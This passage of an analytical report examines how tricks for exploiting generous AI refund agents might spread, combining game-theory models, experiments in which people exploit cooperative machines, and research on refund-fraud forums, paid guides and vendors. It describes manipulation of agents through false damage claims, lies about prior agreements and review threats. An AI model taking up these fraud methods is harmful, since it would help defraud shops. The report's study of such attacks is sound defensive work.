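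Two assumptions behind these balance points are doubtful for AI agents. The first is that a caught exploiter loses something. If the agent only refuses a false claim, the user who made it is no worse off than someone who never tried, so p equals a and exploiters never become less common. They stop spreading only if the agent is strict with everyone. The second is that a check always catches a lie. In the basic game of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, an inspector who checks a cheat catches them with probability λ, and the balance points for cheating and checking are both proportional to 1/λ. An operator whose checks catch only half of the lies would therefore have twice as many exploiters as one whose checks catch them all, and would have to check twice as often. If the fine is too small, even checking everyone would not deter exploiters.

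Checking may also get weaker as cheating spreads. In *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (2026), taxes pay for tax inspectors, so when more people cheat, there is less money to catch them and cheating becomes more attractive. A shop with a fixed number of human reviewers has a similar problem. Suppose its staff can review 60 claims a day, it gets 100 honest claims a day, and cheating pays whenever they review less than half of all claims. Cheating loses money and dies out if there are fewer than 20 false claims a day. Above 20, reviewers cover less than half of the claims, and each new exploiter makes cheating safer for the next one. A popular post that brings in 30 exploiters at once could therefore do lasting damage, even though the same 30 arriving over a year would not.

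Chance can also end the cycle. In the simulations of Ishikawa and Fontanari, typically with 1,000 citizens and 100 or fewer inspectors, each side eventually lost one of its strategies, and copying could not bring it back. Crime usually died out when penalties were either very high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and moderate penalties were the riskiest. When inspectors were very few and therefore adapted very quickly, the result depended on the initial level of crime. If it was above the threshold, all the inspectors started checking and crime died out, but if it was below, they all gave up checking and every citizen became a criminal. These results don't apply directly to a shop, which can resume a check it has dropped, but they do suggest that a trick used by 0.1 percent of customers is dangerous partly because ignoring it is profitable for the moment.

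### When it helps to be slow

An operator can sometimes gain from being slow. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, modelled two species that benefit from each other and found that the slower-evolving one is likely to get a disproportionate share of the benefits. The name plays on the Red Queen effect, in which species in an arms race must keep evolving just to hold their position.

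*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) restates the model with simple numbers. Members of each species are either generous or selfish. If both partners are generous they get 1.5 each, and if both are selfish they get nothing. If only one is generous, that one gets 1 and the selfish one gets 2. Being selfish is therefore better when more than two thirds of the other species is generous, and being generous is better otherwise. In the long run one species becomes entirely selfish and the other entirely generous. If they evolve at the same speed, each species ends up selfish from half of all possible starting points. If one evolves eight times more slowly, it ends up selfish from most starting points.

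The outcome depends on which species changes first. If both are mostly selfish, both would gain by becoming more generous. The faster one does so first, and the slower one can then stay selfish. In a book chapter from the same year, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare this to bargaining, where evolving slowly lets a species commit to a threat because it can't quickly back down. If both species are mostly generous, the faster one turns selfish first and the slower one stays generous. The slower species usually wins because the mostly selfish region covers four ninths of the starting points and the mostly generous region only one ninth.

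In the model that made the Red King effect known, a shop that has always demanded photographs and takes years to reconsider is like the slow, selfish species, and its customers learn to take photographs. An AI agent that starts out generous, with mostly honest users, is in the model's other region, where the faster side gains. So even in this model, being slow would hurt the agent's operator.

The effect is also fragile. When Gokhale and Traulsen increased the number of players in each interaction from two to twenty and kept the difference in speed the same, the faster species won from most starting points. Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* that adding rewards, or making payoffs unequal, could move the advantage from one side to the other.

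The Red King effect needs a relationship that benefits both sides. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* describes later work which found that fast evolution is always an advantage when one side lives at the other's expense, although the paper's own predator and prey models allow either species to get ahead. A shop and its honest customers benefit each other, so slowness might help the shop settle who pays for return postage. But an exploiter gains at the shop's expense, so their relationship is closer to that of predator and prey.

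*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) finds something similar when two players repeatedly reconsider their choices and differ in their sensitivity to payoffs, β. In a prisoner's dilemma, the player with β = 5 defected more often than the one with β = 2 and earned more. In a snowdrift game, which has the same order of payoffs as Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, a player with β = 2 earned more than one with β = 16. When the less sensitive player was stuck in the worse role, it often abandoned that role even though this slightly lowered its payoff at first, and the more sensitive player then gave in. An operator that reacts erratically to small losses might push some customers into accepting stricter terms in this way, but it would not deter an exploiter who earns more by cheating whatever the operator does.

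Speed affects less in these models than the phrase "arms race" suggests. In *From friend to foe and back*, a model of hosts and partners that can drift between helping and harming each other, the relative speed of evolution changes which starting conditions lead to each end point, but not the end points themselves. In the inspection game, the strategy shares circle a single balance point, and speed affects only the path they take around it.

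### Agents that help everyone and agents that discriminate

A few models include AI agents explicitly. In the model by Booker and colleagues, 100 humans play a single-round prisoner's dilemma with each other and with varying numbers of agents. Samaritan agents help everyone, including defectors. Discriminating agents help only cooperators, whom they always recognise in the main version of the model. A human then looks at a randomly chosen human or agent and may copy its behaviour. A defector may therefore start to cooperate after looking at a Samaritan agent, but not after looking at a discriminating agent, which defects against defectors and so gives them nothing new to copy.

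In their equations for very large populations, the number of Samaritans needed depends on β, the intensity of selection. If cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 2, Samaritans bring all humans to cooperate when they make up more than 1 − e^(−β) of the whole population. This threshold is 9.5 percent when β is 0.1, 63 percent when β is 1, and over 99 percent when β is 5. Discriminating agents have to make up more than half of the population whatever β is, because cooperators earn more than defectors only above that share. Fewer Samaritans than discriminating agents are therefore needed when β is below about 0.7, and more when it is above. Samaritans achieve much less below their threshold. If they make up 10 percent of the population and β is 1, only about 6 percent of humans cooperate.

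Booker and colleagues describe a low β as a slow-moving society, where people are cautious about changing their behaviour. The result was similar when each player interacted only with a few neighbours, on a grid or in a network with a few very well-connected members. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the same work, adds that people who can tell humans from AI agents cooperate more when they disregard how well the agents are doing. This makes sense because a Samaritan that defectors exploit does poorly, and people who noticed this would be less inclined to copy it.

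This seems to support using generous agents where tricks spread slowly, but it doesn't transfer well to a shop. A defector earns 1 point more than a cooperator however many Samaritans there are, so Samaritans increase cooperation only when humans copy them. If humans copied only other humans, cooperation would die out at every value of β above zero. A shop's customers have no refunds to grant, so they can hardly copy its agent, but they can copy another customer's false claim.

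Song and colleagues extended the comparison to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a receiver a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer. In their main example, proposers offer either 50 or 10 percent, and receivers either accept anything or insist on 50 percent. The 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers never change roles and copy only people in the same role. Samaritan proposers always offer half, and Samaritan receivers always insist on half, so "Samaritan" here includes agents that are unconditionally strict.

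The strict receivers promoted fairness far more than the generous proposers did. When β was 0.1, a single strict receiver was enough to make both groups of humans fair. A single generous proposer made the human proposers fair, but only some of the human receivers. When β was 100, making both groups fair took about 58 strict receivers, and generous proposers on their own had no effect on either group. They could still replace some of the strict receivers, as a mixture of 20 strict receivers and 38 generous proposers was also enough.

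Song and colleagues then added discriminating proposers, which offer half to receivers who would reject anything less and 10 percent to everyone else. About eight were enough when β was 100. However, they led almost entirely to fairness in only about half of the combinations of payoffs, numbers of agents and values of β that the researchers tried, compared with about 88 percent for Samaritans. The figures are not quite comparable, because the Samaritan tests included strict receivers as well as generous proposers. The discriminating proposers also knew in advance what each receiver would accept.

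A customer who asks for a refund is in some ways like the proposer in the ultimatum game, and the agent that accepts or refuses is like the receiver. On that reading, the result favours strict agents, especially where people quickly copy whatever works. But the receiver in the game sees exactly how unfair an offer is, while a shop agent has to guess whether a claim is false.

These agents never update, so the models have no update lag to compare with the speed of copying. Song and colleagues leave learning agents to future research, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* acknowledges that hard-coded agents are far simpler than current autonomous ones.

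## Experiments: whether people exploit generous machines and copy profitable tricks

In the copying models, how far a trick spreads depends on the ceiling share and on how readily people copy profitable tricks. Experimenters can measure how many people take advantage of a generous machine, and who copies someone else after watching them profit. Nearly all of these experiments use small sums of money and the kinds of game described above.

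In these games, exploiting a partner means defecting while the partner cooperates. The rules allow this, and it doesn't require lying. The results therefore show how people treat a machine that is open to exploitation, and they probably overstate how many people would falsely report a broken parcel.

### One-off games with a cooperative machine

Karpus and colleagues ran nine online experiments with a total of 1,975 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played one game and knew whether the partner was a person or an AI agent. The agent was a simple program that cooperated as often as human players had in the same position.

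The trust game shows exploitation most clearly, because the second player chooses knowing that the first has cooperated. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then either shares, which gives both 70 points, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so taking the 100 points paid 60 cents more than sharing.

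| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% |

Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that two defectors both get nothing. In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 points instead of 100, so beating the machine means earning less. Few participants were willing to do that, and the small gap in the stag hunt could easily be chance. In the reciprocity game, which the researchers designed, the partner takes a risk for the participant's sake with nothing extra to gain. The participant then either gives both players a dollar or keeps two dollars. Most people kept the two dollars when the partner was an AI agent, and they felt significantly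 less guilty about it than those who had done the same to a person.

In the trust game, 83 percent of second players predicted that an AI first player would cooperate and 79 percent predicted that a human one would, so mistrust does not explain the difference.

In the trust game, the better rule for the first player also depends on the share of second players who take everything. If that share is x, a first player who always hands over the decision earns 70(1 − x) points on average, while one who always ends the game at once earns 30. Trusting is therefore the better rule while x is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. When the first player was human, 25 percent of second players took everything, so trusting earned about 53 points on average. When the first player was an AI agent, 66 percent did, so trusting earned about 24 points, less than the agent would have earned by ending every game at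 once.

This may depend on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In Japan, 56 percent of second players shared with a trusting AI agent. The other 44 percent exploited it, which is below the threshold, and a trusting agent would have averaged about 39 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated with people and AI agents at almost the same rate, 41 and 42 percent.

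People in Japan seem to exploit cooperative machines less than people in the United States do, though this is clear only for the trust game. The researchers conclude that the tendency is absent in Japan, but their data cannot show that. Japanese second players shared with a human 66 percent of the time, ten percentage points more often than with an AI agent. This difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers estimate that the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

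Guilt is a possible reason. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while American participants who had done so averaged 0.7. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5. The study doesn't show whether guilt held people back, since those who felt guilty had exploited the agent anyway.

All second players could see the exploitative option on the screen, so the share who chose it is close to the maximum for that game. It was 66 percent for American participants with an AI partner, 44 percent for Japanese participants with an AI partner, and 25 percent for Americans with a human partner. A false refund claim requires a lie, which should deter some people, but it may bring in far more than 60 cents. If only a tenth of the 66 percent were willing to lie, they would make up 6.6 percent, slightly above the 6.25 percent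 threshold in the earlier shop example.

The points an AI agent earned usually went to no one, so exploiting it arguably harmed nobody. In some of their repeat experiments, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the agent was earning money for an institution, which is closer to what a shop's agent does. Participants in the trust game still exploited it more than they exploited people.

### Repeated games and conversation

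A shop's customers can come back and deal with its agent repeatedly. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of repetition in a laboratory, where some participants played with people and others with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. Participants were about as likely to cooperate with the agent as with people in single-round prisoner's dilemmas, but less likely to cooperate with it in games with a fixed number of rounds. The researchers also asked participants what they expected the other player to do. Participants defected while expecting cooperation more often when playing with the agent, even though a person stood to lose.

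The single-round result conflicts with the American one. These participants may have been more considerate because they were in a laboratory or because their agent represented a person. If so, that consideration did not extend to the repeated games, which would be a problem for a shop with many returning customers.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found more encouraging results. In their experiment, 234 people at two British universities each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After every round there was an 80 percent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Of these people, 180 played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and 54 played against another person. The model started each game with no memory of the previous ones.

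| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% |

Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64 percent of games, and the human defected first in nearly all of those. Defecting was a poor way to make money. Players earned 30 points each for mutual cooperation, 17 each for mutual defection, and 37 for defecting against a cooperator. Over five rounds, someone who always cooperated with GPT-5.2 could expect about 150 points. Someone who always defected would get about 37 + 4 × 17 = 105, because the model nearly always retaliated, often until the game ended.

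Even so, Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 percent of the people who couldn't chat followed a strategy of always defecting. Some of them apparently learned to cooperate, as the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 percent in the first three games to 52 percent in the last three.

A single conversation before the game almost eliminated unconditional defection, and the effect did not fade with experience. The researchers suggest that the chat let both sides agree to cooperate, and that GPT-5.2 then did what it said it would. The group without chat played at a different university from the two groups that chatted with the model, but this seems unlikely to explain a jump of 35 points.

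Customers can also use chat to deceive a shop's agent. In this experiment, a participant who promised to cooperate and then defected gained 7 points only once, because GPT-5.2 saw every move after each round. A shop's agent that believes a false story about a broken parcel may never find out. The experiment is good evidence that people cooperate with a machine that can see what they do and respond to it, but it provides little evidence about how they treat a machine that can't check what they say.

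Participants also seemed to treat GPT-5.2 differently from a person even when they cooperated with both. Under the same chat rules, the most common strategy was tit for tat against a person and unconditional cooperation against the model. But these strategies look the same until somebody defects, and when participants played the model with chat before every round, only 16 percent of rounds came after a defection. The estimates therefore can't reliably separate people who would never exploit the model from people who hadn't been provoked.

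#### Which kind of agent people cooperate with

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, compared three AI personas in the prisoner's dilemma. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds, with a new partner in each round. The two players exchanged four messages before choosing. The AI partners all ran on GPT-4, with instructions that set their persona. The cooperative agent aimed to help the human, the selfish agent pursued its own interests, and the fair agent weighed both sides' interests with a slight preference for its own.

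People cooperated with the fair agent as much as they did with each other. They cooperated much less with the cooperative agent, which kept nearly all its promises, and least with the selfish agent. Participants rated the cooperative agent as more trustworthy and likable than a human partner, but many of them took advantage of it.

The cooperative persona most resembles a shop's agent that grants every request. Its failure is consistent with the high cooperation with GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 played several rounds with the same person and punished defection. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) similarly reports that cooperation in groups of people and AI agents depended on the members' behaviour rather than their identity.

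The fair agent sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected, mostly to avoid a risk or an unequal result. Across the three kinds of agent, people cooperated most with those that occasionally broke a promise and least with those that did so often. This is mainly a comparison between kinds of agent, so it does not show that people would treat a cooperative agent better if it started breaking promises. A more useful interpretation is that people cooperated with an agent that looked after its own interests to some degree.

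### People against generous and extortionate programs

Press and Dyson discovered strategies that fix the relation between the two players' payoffs. These strategies allow a cleaner test of generosity because the experimenter can program one version that favours the machine and another that favours the human, and give people the same kind of financial reason to cooperate with both.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 German students played 60 rounds against such programs, without being told that their partner was a program or how long the game would last. The strongly generous program always cooperated after the student had cooperated. After the student defected, it cooperated 18 percent of the time if it had cooperated in that round and 36 percent of the time if it had also defected. The strongly extortionate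 program cooperated only 69 percent of the time after mutual cooperation, and never after mutual defection. The experiment also included a milder version of each program.

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, while the generous programs earned less than their opponents. But the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated with them 68 percent of the time and with extortioners only 34 percent. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. By then, a third of the students facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all, even though refusing lost them money. A student who cooperated 10 percent less often with the strong extortioner lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

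Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found the opposite only under certain conditions. They had 256 students in China play against the two strong programs, and varied the length of the game and what the students knew. The table shows which program earned more.

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students not told they faced a computer | Generous | Generous |
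| Students told they faced a computer | No clear difference | Extortionate |

The 2014 result held up when the researchers repeated the experiment under the original conditions. In the long games where students knew about the computer, however, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, so constant mutual cooperation would have given each side 3 points a round.

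Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the reversal to two conditions that must occur together. People who know they are facing a machine are less likely to insist on fairness, so they have less reason to punish it. They also need time to discover that giving in earns more. Always cooperating with the extortioner earns 1.91 points a round, compared with 1 point for never cooperating. Among the informed students in the long games, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 percent in the first hundred rounds to 76 percent in the last hundred. Students who thought they might be facing a person did not make this shift, even over 500 rounds.

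Informed students cooperated with the generous program 65 percent of the time, no more than they did with the extortioner. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the same study, reports that the students earned 2.75 points a round against the generous program. Defecting had therefore lowered their own earnings by about 0.25 points a round and the program's by 0.74.

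A student who defected against this program every time would have averaged about 2.23 points, while the program averaged 0.69. Compared with mutual cooperation, the exploiter thus loses only a third as much as the program does. In the helping game that Stewart and Plotkin analysed, a generous strategy needed exploiters to lose at least about half as much as it did. The program was probably too forgiving to do well against people willing to test it, even though testing it never raised their scores in the long run.

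People seem to care less about fairness when they know their partner is a machine. They exploit a generous machine more readily, as the American trust games showed, and put up with an extortionate one for longer. Petrova (2026) describes a related finding in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*. People were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew that an AI system was deciding for their partner, but behaved normally when they were unsure.

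The students could not leave the game, whereas a customer who feels cheated can shop elsewhere, so it would be rash to conclude that a shop should have its agent drive the hardest bargain it can with customers. An operator might fairly conclude that a firm but predictable agent would cause less resentment than a firm human employee, but that is still a guess because none of these experiments involved customers.

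Users can also extort an agent, for instance by threatening a bad review unless it keeps giving them discounts. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to get more than their partner by cooperating less. These attempts succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, they made cooperation collapse. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), people who played extortionately against other people beat their partners but earned less than generous players, unless the experimenters paid a €10 bonus for winning. In both studies, the victims could fight back by defecting, which an agent that never refuses could not do.

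### Whether people copy what pays

So far each participant has acted alone. For a trick to spread, people must also notice that it works for others and adopt it themselves. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the rule people use to copy each other, which modellers usually assume. They arranged people on a virtual grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with the neighbours and could change strategy between rounds. A player who switched to a strategy that no neighbour was using couldn't have been copying them, so the grid helped to separate copying from exploration (trying something without an example to follow). People explored more often than many models assume.

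Exploration matters because it gives a trick many starting points. In the earlier shop example, exploiters passed the threshold after about 19.5 days. Suppose that every day one in a hundred of the willing users who haven't yet used the trick also hits on it independently. The equation becomes

dx/dt = r x(1 − x/K) + 0.01(K − x)

and exploiters pass the threshold after about ten days. The one percent is invented, and an elaborate trick would be much harder to stumble on than a simple false claim. For simple claims, though, an operator that has one popular post taken down may gain less time than it expects.

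The usual copying rule also assumes that people care only about a strategy's payoff. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) checked this kind of assumption against data from a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They define a selfish learner as one who adopts a change in strategy only if it raises the learner's own payoff. Selfish learning could not explain how people behaved when earning the most meant accepting an unfair result. It may describe people better when the partner is a machine, since the students who knew they faced a computer did eventually accept an unfair result for the money.

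When a behavior is dishonest, different social motives affect whether people copy it. In *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009) tested whether people cheat more after seeing someone else get away with it. Students at Carnegie Mellon University worked on number puzzles and paid themselves for each one they reported solving. An actor posing as another participant announced that he had finished, far too early for this to be true, and left with the maximum payment. Cheating increased when he appeared to be a fellow student but decreased when he wore a T-shirt from the nearby University of Pittsburgh. In a second experiment, he only asked a question about cheating, which drew attention to the possibility, and the other students cheated less.

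If this holds more widely, a refund trick should spread best among people who see each other as the same sort of person, such as members of a bargain-hunting forum. News that a criminal gang uses it might even put them off. The result deserves some caution because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in other papers. Gino denies misconduct, and Harvard's findings did not concern this experiment, but an independent repetition would make the result easier to rely on.

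Wang, Song and colleagues' study of AI personas indirectly supports the idea that people follow what they think is normal. Participants earned a bonus for correctly guessing how often others in their group had cooperated. This guess predicted a participant's own cooperation better than any opinion about the partner's trustworthiness, intelligence or fairness. With the cooperative agent, guesses were polarised, as some participants expected others to cooperate in return and some expected others to exploit it.

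A post saying that everyone claims refunds from a certain shop could therefore do harm even if it taught no new technique, because it could persuade people who already knew the trick that it was common. That would raise the ceiling share, as in the model of welfare benefits mentioned earlier. The study can't establish that beliefs about others affect behaviour, because people who defect may simply assume that others are like them. To find out, an experimenter would have to change what participants believe about others and see whether their behaviour changes.

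Sharing might also teach people to stop cheating. Against the generous program in the 500-round games, defecting earned more than cooperating in the next round whatever had just happened. After mutual cooperation, for example, it earned 5 points instead of 3. But the program then cooperated less, which reduced what the player could earn later. Students had to work this out for themselves, and Xu and colleagues report that cooperation kept rising for about the first 250 rounds. Another player could have told them that steady cooperation earns the most. Whether shared experience helps or harms an operator may therefore depend on whether exploiting its agent is profitable in the long run. If an agent pays every false claim and keeps no record, exploiters can truthfully tell others that it is worth continuing.

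The exploitation experiments gave people no chance to pass on advice. Hilbe and colleagues separated their students with opaque partitions, gave them pseudonyms and forbade them to talk even after the experiment. Anwar and Georgalos allowed conversation, but only with the partner in the game. Isolation is good practice for measuring how one person treats a machine, because a neighbour's remark would distort the result.

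To study how exploits spread, researchers could let each player leave a note about the AI agent for the next player, and compare the results with those of a group that receives no notes. They could then replace the agent's rule halfway through and count how many players it takes before the notes describe the new rule. Without an experiment like this, laboratory work can suggest a value for the ceiling share K in the logistic model, but not for the growth rate r.

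## Forum and chat records: how refund tricks are taught and sold

Refund fraudsters already use web forums and groups on the messaging app Telegram to tell each other which shops pay out, what to claim and what has stopped working. Their targets are mostly human staff and automated refund systems, so these forum and chat records don't measure how people treat AI agents. They are still the closest large-scale evidence on how techniques for extracting concessions spread, because the fraudsters want real goods and can talk to each other freely.

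*Having Your Cake and Eating It* (Sun, Oest and colleagues, 2021) studies a trade it calls concession abuse as a service. A client buys something online, keeps it, and pays a seller to talk the shop into a refund or a free replacement. The researchers gathered about 8 million posts from four forums, labelled 4,000 threads by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. It identified about 57,000 threads on the subject, in which 2,251 sellers offered their services. The sellers' advertisements named 264 shops.

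Sellers of refund tricks prefer large shops, which are more willing to lose money to keep a customer happy. A shop's share of exploiters therefore depends partly on how generous it is compared with other shops. The copying models leave this out because their users have only one agent to exploit. A shop that becomes more lenient than its competitors could attract people who already know how to cheat, even if nobody new learns a trick.

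Some tricks depend on human staff. For example, a caller may lie to one employee about what another has already agreed to. An AI agent that reads the full case record should not fall for this, but one that can't see the record might fall for it every time.

### How long it takes to learn

Among 94 newcomers who first reported a failure and later a success, half had reported a success within 47 days and 80 percent within 293 days. Sun and colleagues conclude that half of novices learn to defraud a shop within 47 days. But their sample leaves out people who gave up after failing, succeeded at the first attempt or never posted about it, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly a typical newcomer learns.

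Another 116 people started by asking to buy a refund and later advertised refunds themselves, half of them within 67 days. One person joined a forum, tried to hire a seller, then asked for help with their own fraud, and was selling the service 142 days after joining.

These times are long compared with the earlier example, in which the number of exploiters doubled every three days. But these newcomers were learning to argue with staff and get around checks, while someone who reads that an agent refunds any claim under $20 has almost nothing to learn.

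The researchers also joined a Telegram group run by a well-known seller, where 1,076 members posted nearly 18,000 messages between November 2019 and February 2020. Members shared 227 screenshots of refunds. The 85 that showed an amount added up to $81,159, or about $955 each. If the screenshots are genuine, the total refunded was at least that much, since the other screenshots showed no amount and many clients may have posted nothing. Two large American retailers confirmed several of the frauds, but nobody checked every screenshot.

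### What honest customers will put up with

Sun and colleagues interviewed the same two retailers about possible countermeasures. One worried about making things harder for legitimate customers, and the researchers found merchants generally reluctant to share data on attacks against them. The researchers therefore surveyed 236 North American shoppers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, about how they would react to stricter rules.

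| If a shop did this before giving a refund without a return | Would stop buying there |
| --- | --- |
| Investigated the claim | 13.1% |
| Investigated only claims for expensive goods | 9.8% |
| Asked for extra proof, such as a video or a police report | 31.4% |

Some shoppers who objected to giving proof felt the shop was questioning their honesty. Others pointed out that it is hard to prove a parcel never arrived.

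The answers help to estimate g, the extra profit that a generous rule earns from each honest user. Suppose 5 percent of honest customers have a genuine problem, and each customer who leaves costs the shop $100 in future profit. If asking for proof drives away 31.4 percent of those with a problem, not asking is worth 0.05 × 0.314 × $100, or $1.57 per honest customer. With a loss of $30 per exploiter, the threshold share of exploiters is 1.57/31.57, or about 5 percent. If the strict shop only investigates claims, g falls to about $0.66 and the threshold to about 2 percent. So the fewer honest customers a shop's checks drive away, the smaller the share of exploiters at which a strict rule becomes more profitable.

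The $100 and 5 percent figures are invented, and people who say they would leave a shop often stay. Photographs have also become weaker proof now that AI can fake damage. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) explores this problem through interviews with merchants and platform workers.

### How many people take part

*Return to sender* (Button, Cross and colleagues, 2026) draws on 494,267 posts collected in late 2024 from the refund boards of two cybercrime forums, Nulled and Cracked, and from 294 Telegram channels. The researchers counted 23,439 accounts, only 2,636 of which had posted ten or more times. They estimate that 60,000 to 90,000 people may take part in organised refund fraud, including those who leave no visible trace.

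The estimate comes from multiplying the number of accounts by 2.7 to 4.2, a range from earlier research on hidden online communities. The multiplication actually gives about 63,000 to 98,000. The estimate is rough because one person may have accounts on both forums and several on Telegram, and the refund trade may have more or fewer silent members than other communities. Many clients also contact a seller directly and never post.

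Nobody has counted the honest users, so the exploiters' share is unknown. Even if there were only 100 million online shoppers, 90,000 exploiters would be 0.09 percent of them, far below the 6.25 percent threshold in the earlier example. But a regular refunder may make dozens of claims and choose the shops that pay most easily, so regular refunders could account for a much larger share of the claims at a generous shop.

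Button and colleagues also cite an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that fraud and abuse make up 15 percent of the value of American returns. The estimate covers both physical and online shops, and includes people who have never visited a fraud forum. Neither figure gives the share of a shop's users who are exploiters, which the threshold calculation requires.

The records do suggest growth. Posts on Nulled's refund board go back to 2017, and Cracked's board became active in 2020. On both, people started the most threads in 2023, while most of the Telegram posts date from 2024. This pattern may partly reflect missing data, since many older Telegram links no longer worked when the researchers tried them. Sun and colleagues have better evidence of growth for an earlier period. On two general forums, the number of new members involved in refund fraud kept rising up to 2018, while overall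 registrations were flat or falling.

The growth of this community over several years is different from the spread of one trick. If the number of accounts on the three platforms had grown at a constant percentage rate from one in early 2017 to 23,439 in late 2024, it would have doubled about every six months. But a seller can announce a new trick to thousands of subscribers in one message, so the logistic curve, in which each user copies another, doesn't describe the first day.

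Members' accounts of their own success deserve little trust. Button and colleagues found 654 claimed amounts in their first sample, with a median of $1,032 and a mean of $2,419. The largest, $200,000, was one member's boast about what people he knew had made in a month. Without it, the mean is about $2,116. Other members sometimes demanded a screenshot and didn't get one.

The sample is also lopsided. The researchers chose fifteen conversations at random to read closely, but 98 percent of the posts in them came from a single Telegram channel. They then added a second large channel, run by one seller, because its members often discussed the UK and help from retail employees. The study's findings on refunders' attitudes may therefore largely describe the friends and customers in these two channels.

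### Free advice, paid guides and refunds for hire

Free advice usually starts when a member asks whether a certain shop pays out or what to do after a refusal, and others answer from experience. The answers stay online, so other people can search for them later. This mainly raises r, the speed at which a technique reaches people who are already willing to use it. It doesn't necessarily change the ceiling share, which is based on the assumption that everyone knows the technique.

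Free advice could raise the ceiling indirectly by making fraud seem normal. But both studies also found forum members telling each other to leave small businesses alone, and one of Button and colleagues' refunders asked whether a false claim would hurt the delivery driver. The ceiling for the same trick may therefore be lower at a family restaurant than at a large company. People probably feel little of this sympathy for an AI agent working for a large company, especially if they feel as little guilt about exploiting machines as the American participants in the trust game did.

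Charging for guides limits who learns a technique, at least at first. On one price list that Sun and colleagues found, a basic e-book cost €69, a single method up to €180 and personal mentoring €450. The security company Flare more recently found guides selling for $50 to $300, according to SC Media's *Refund fraud evolves into packaged digital products on underground markets*. These prices deter people who are only curious, but a buyer can earn the money back with one or two refunds and then has a strong incentive to continue. The list that Sun and colleagues found also included a €50 guide to starting a refund service, so buyers can also become sellers.

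Hiring a vendor is the route most likely to raise the ceiling share, because the client doesn't need to understand the technique or lie to anyone in person. People who are too nervous to make a false claim by phone, or who feel that doing so is too much like fraud, may be willing to fill in a form and let someone else make the claim. Button and colleagues found that fourteen vendors offering refunds from Amazon's UK shop charged between 13 and 30 percent of the refund. The vendors in the 2021 study charged about 15 to 30 percent.

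That study also found minimum fees of $30 to $50, which help protect a shop that gives only small concessions. A client who paid a $30 fee for a $20 refund would lose $10, so a vendor would struggle to sell refunds capped that low. The protection isn't complete, since one client in the later records praised a vendor for a refund of only $65. A vendor who could automate conversations with an AI agent might also be able to charge much less.

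Clients take risks too. They hand over the login to their shopping account, and one vendor threatened in its terms to publish the personal details of anyone who didn't pay and have the shop report them to the police. Many vendors take the money or the account and disappear. Satisfied clients post endorsements, but these are weak evidence of good service. According to *DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal Telegram channels, most channels restrict comments, which makes it hard for unhappy buyers to warn others. Distrust probably keeps many potential clients from hiring anyone.

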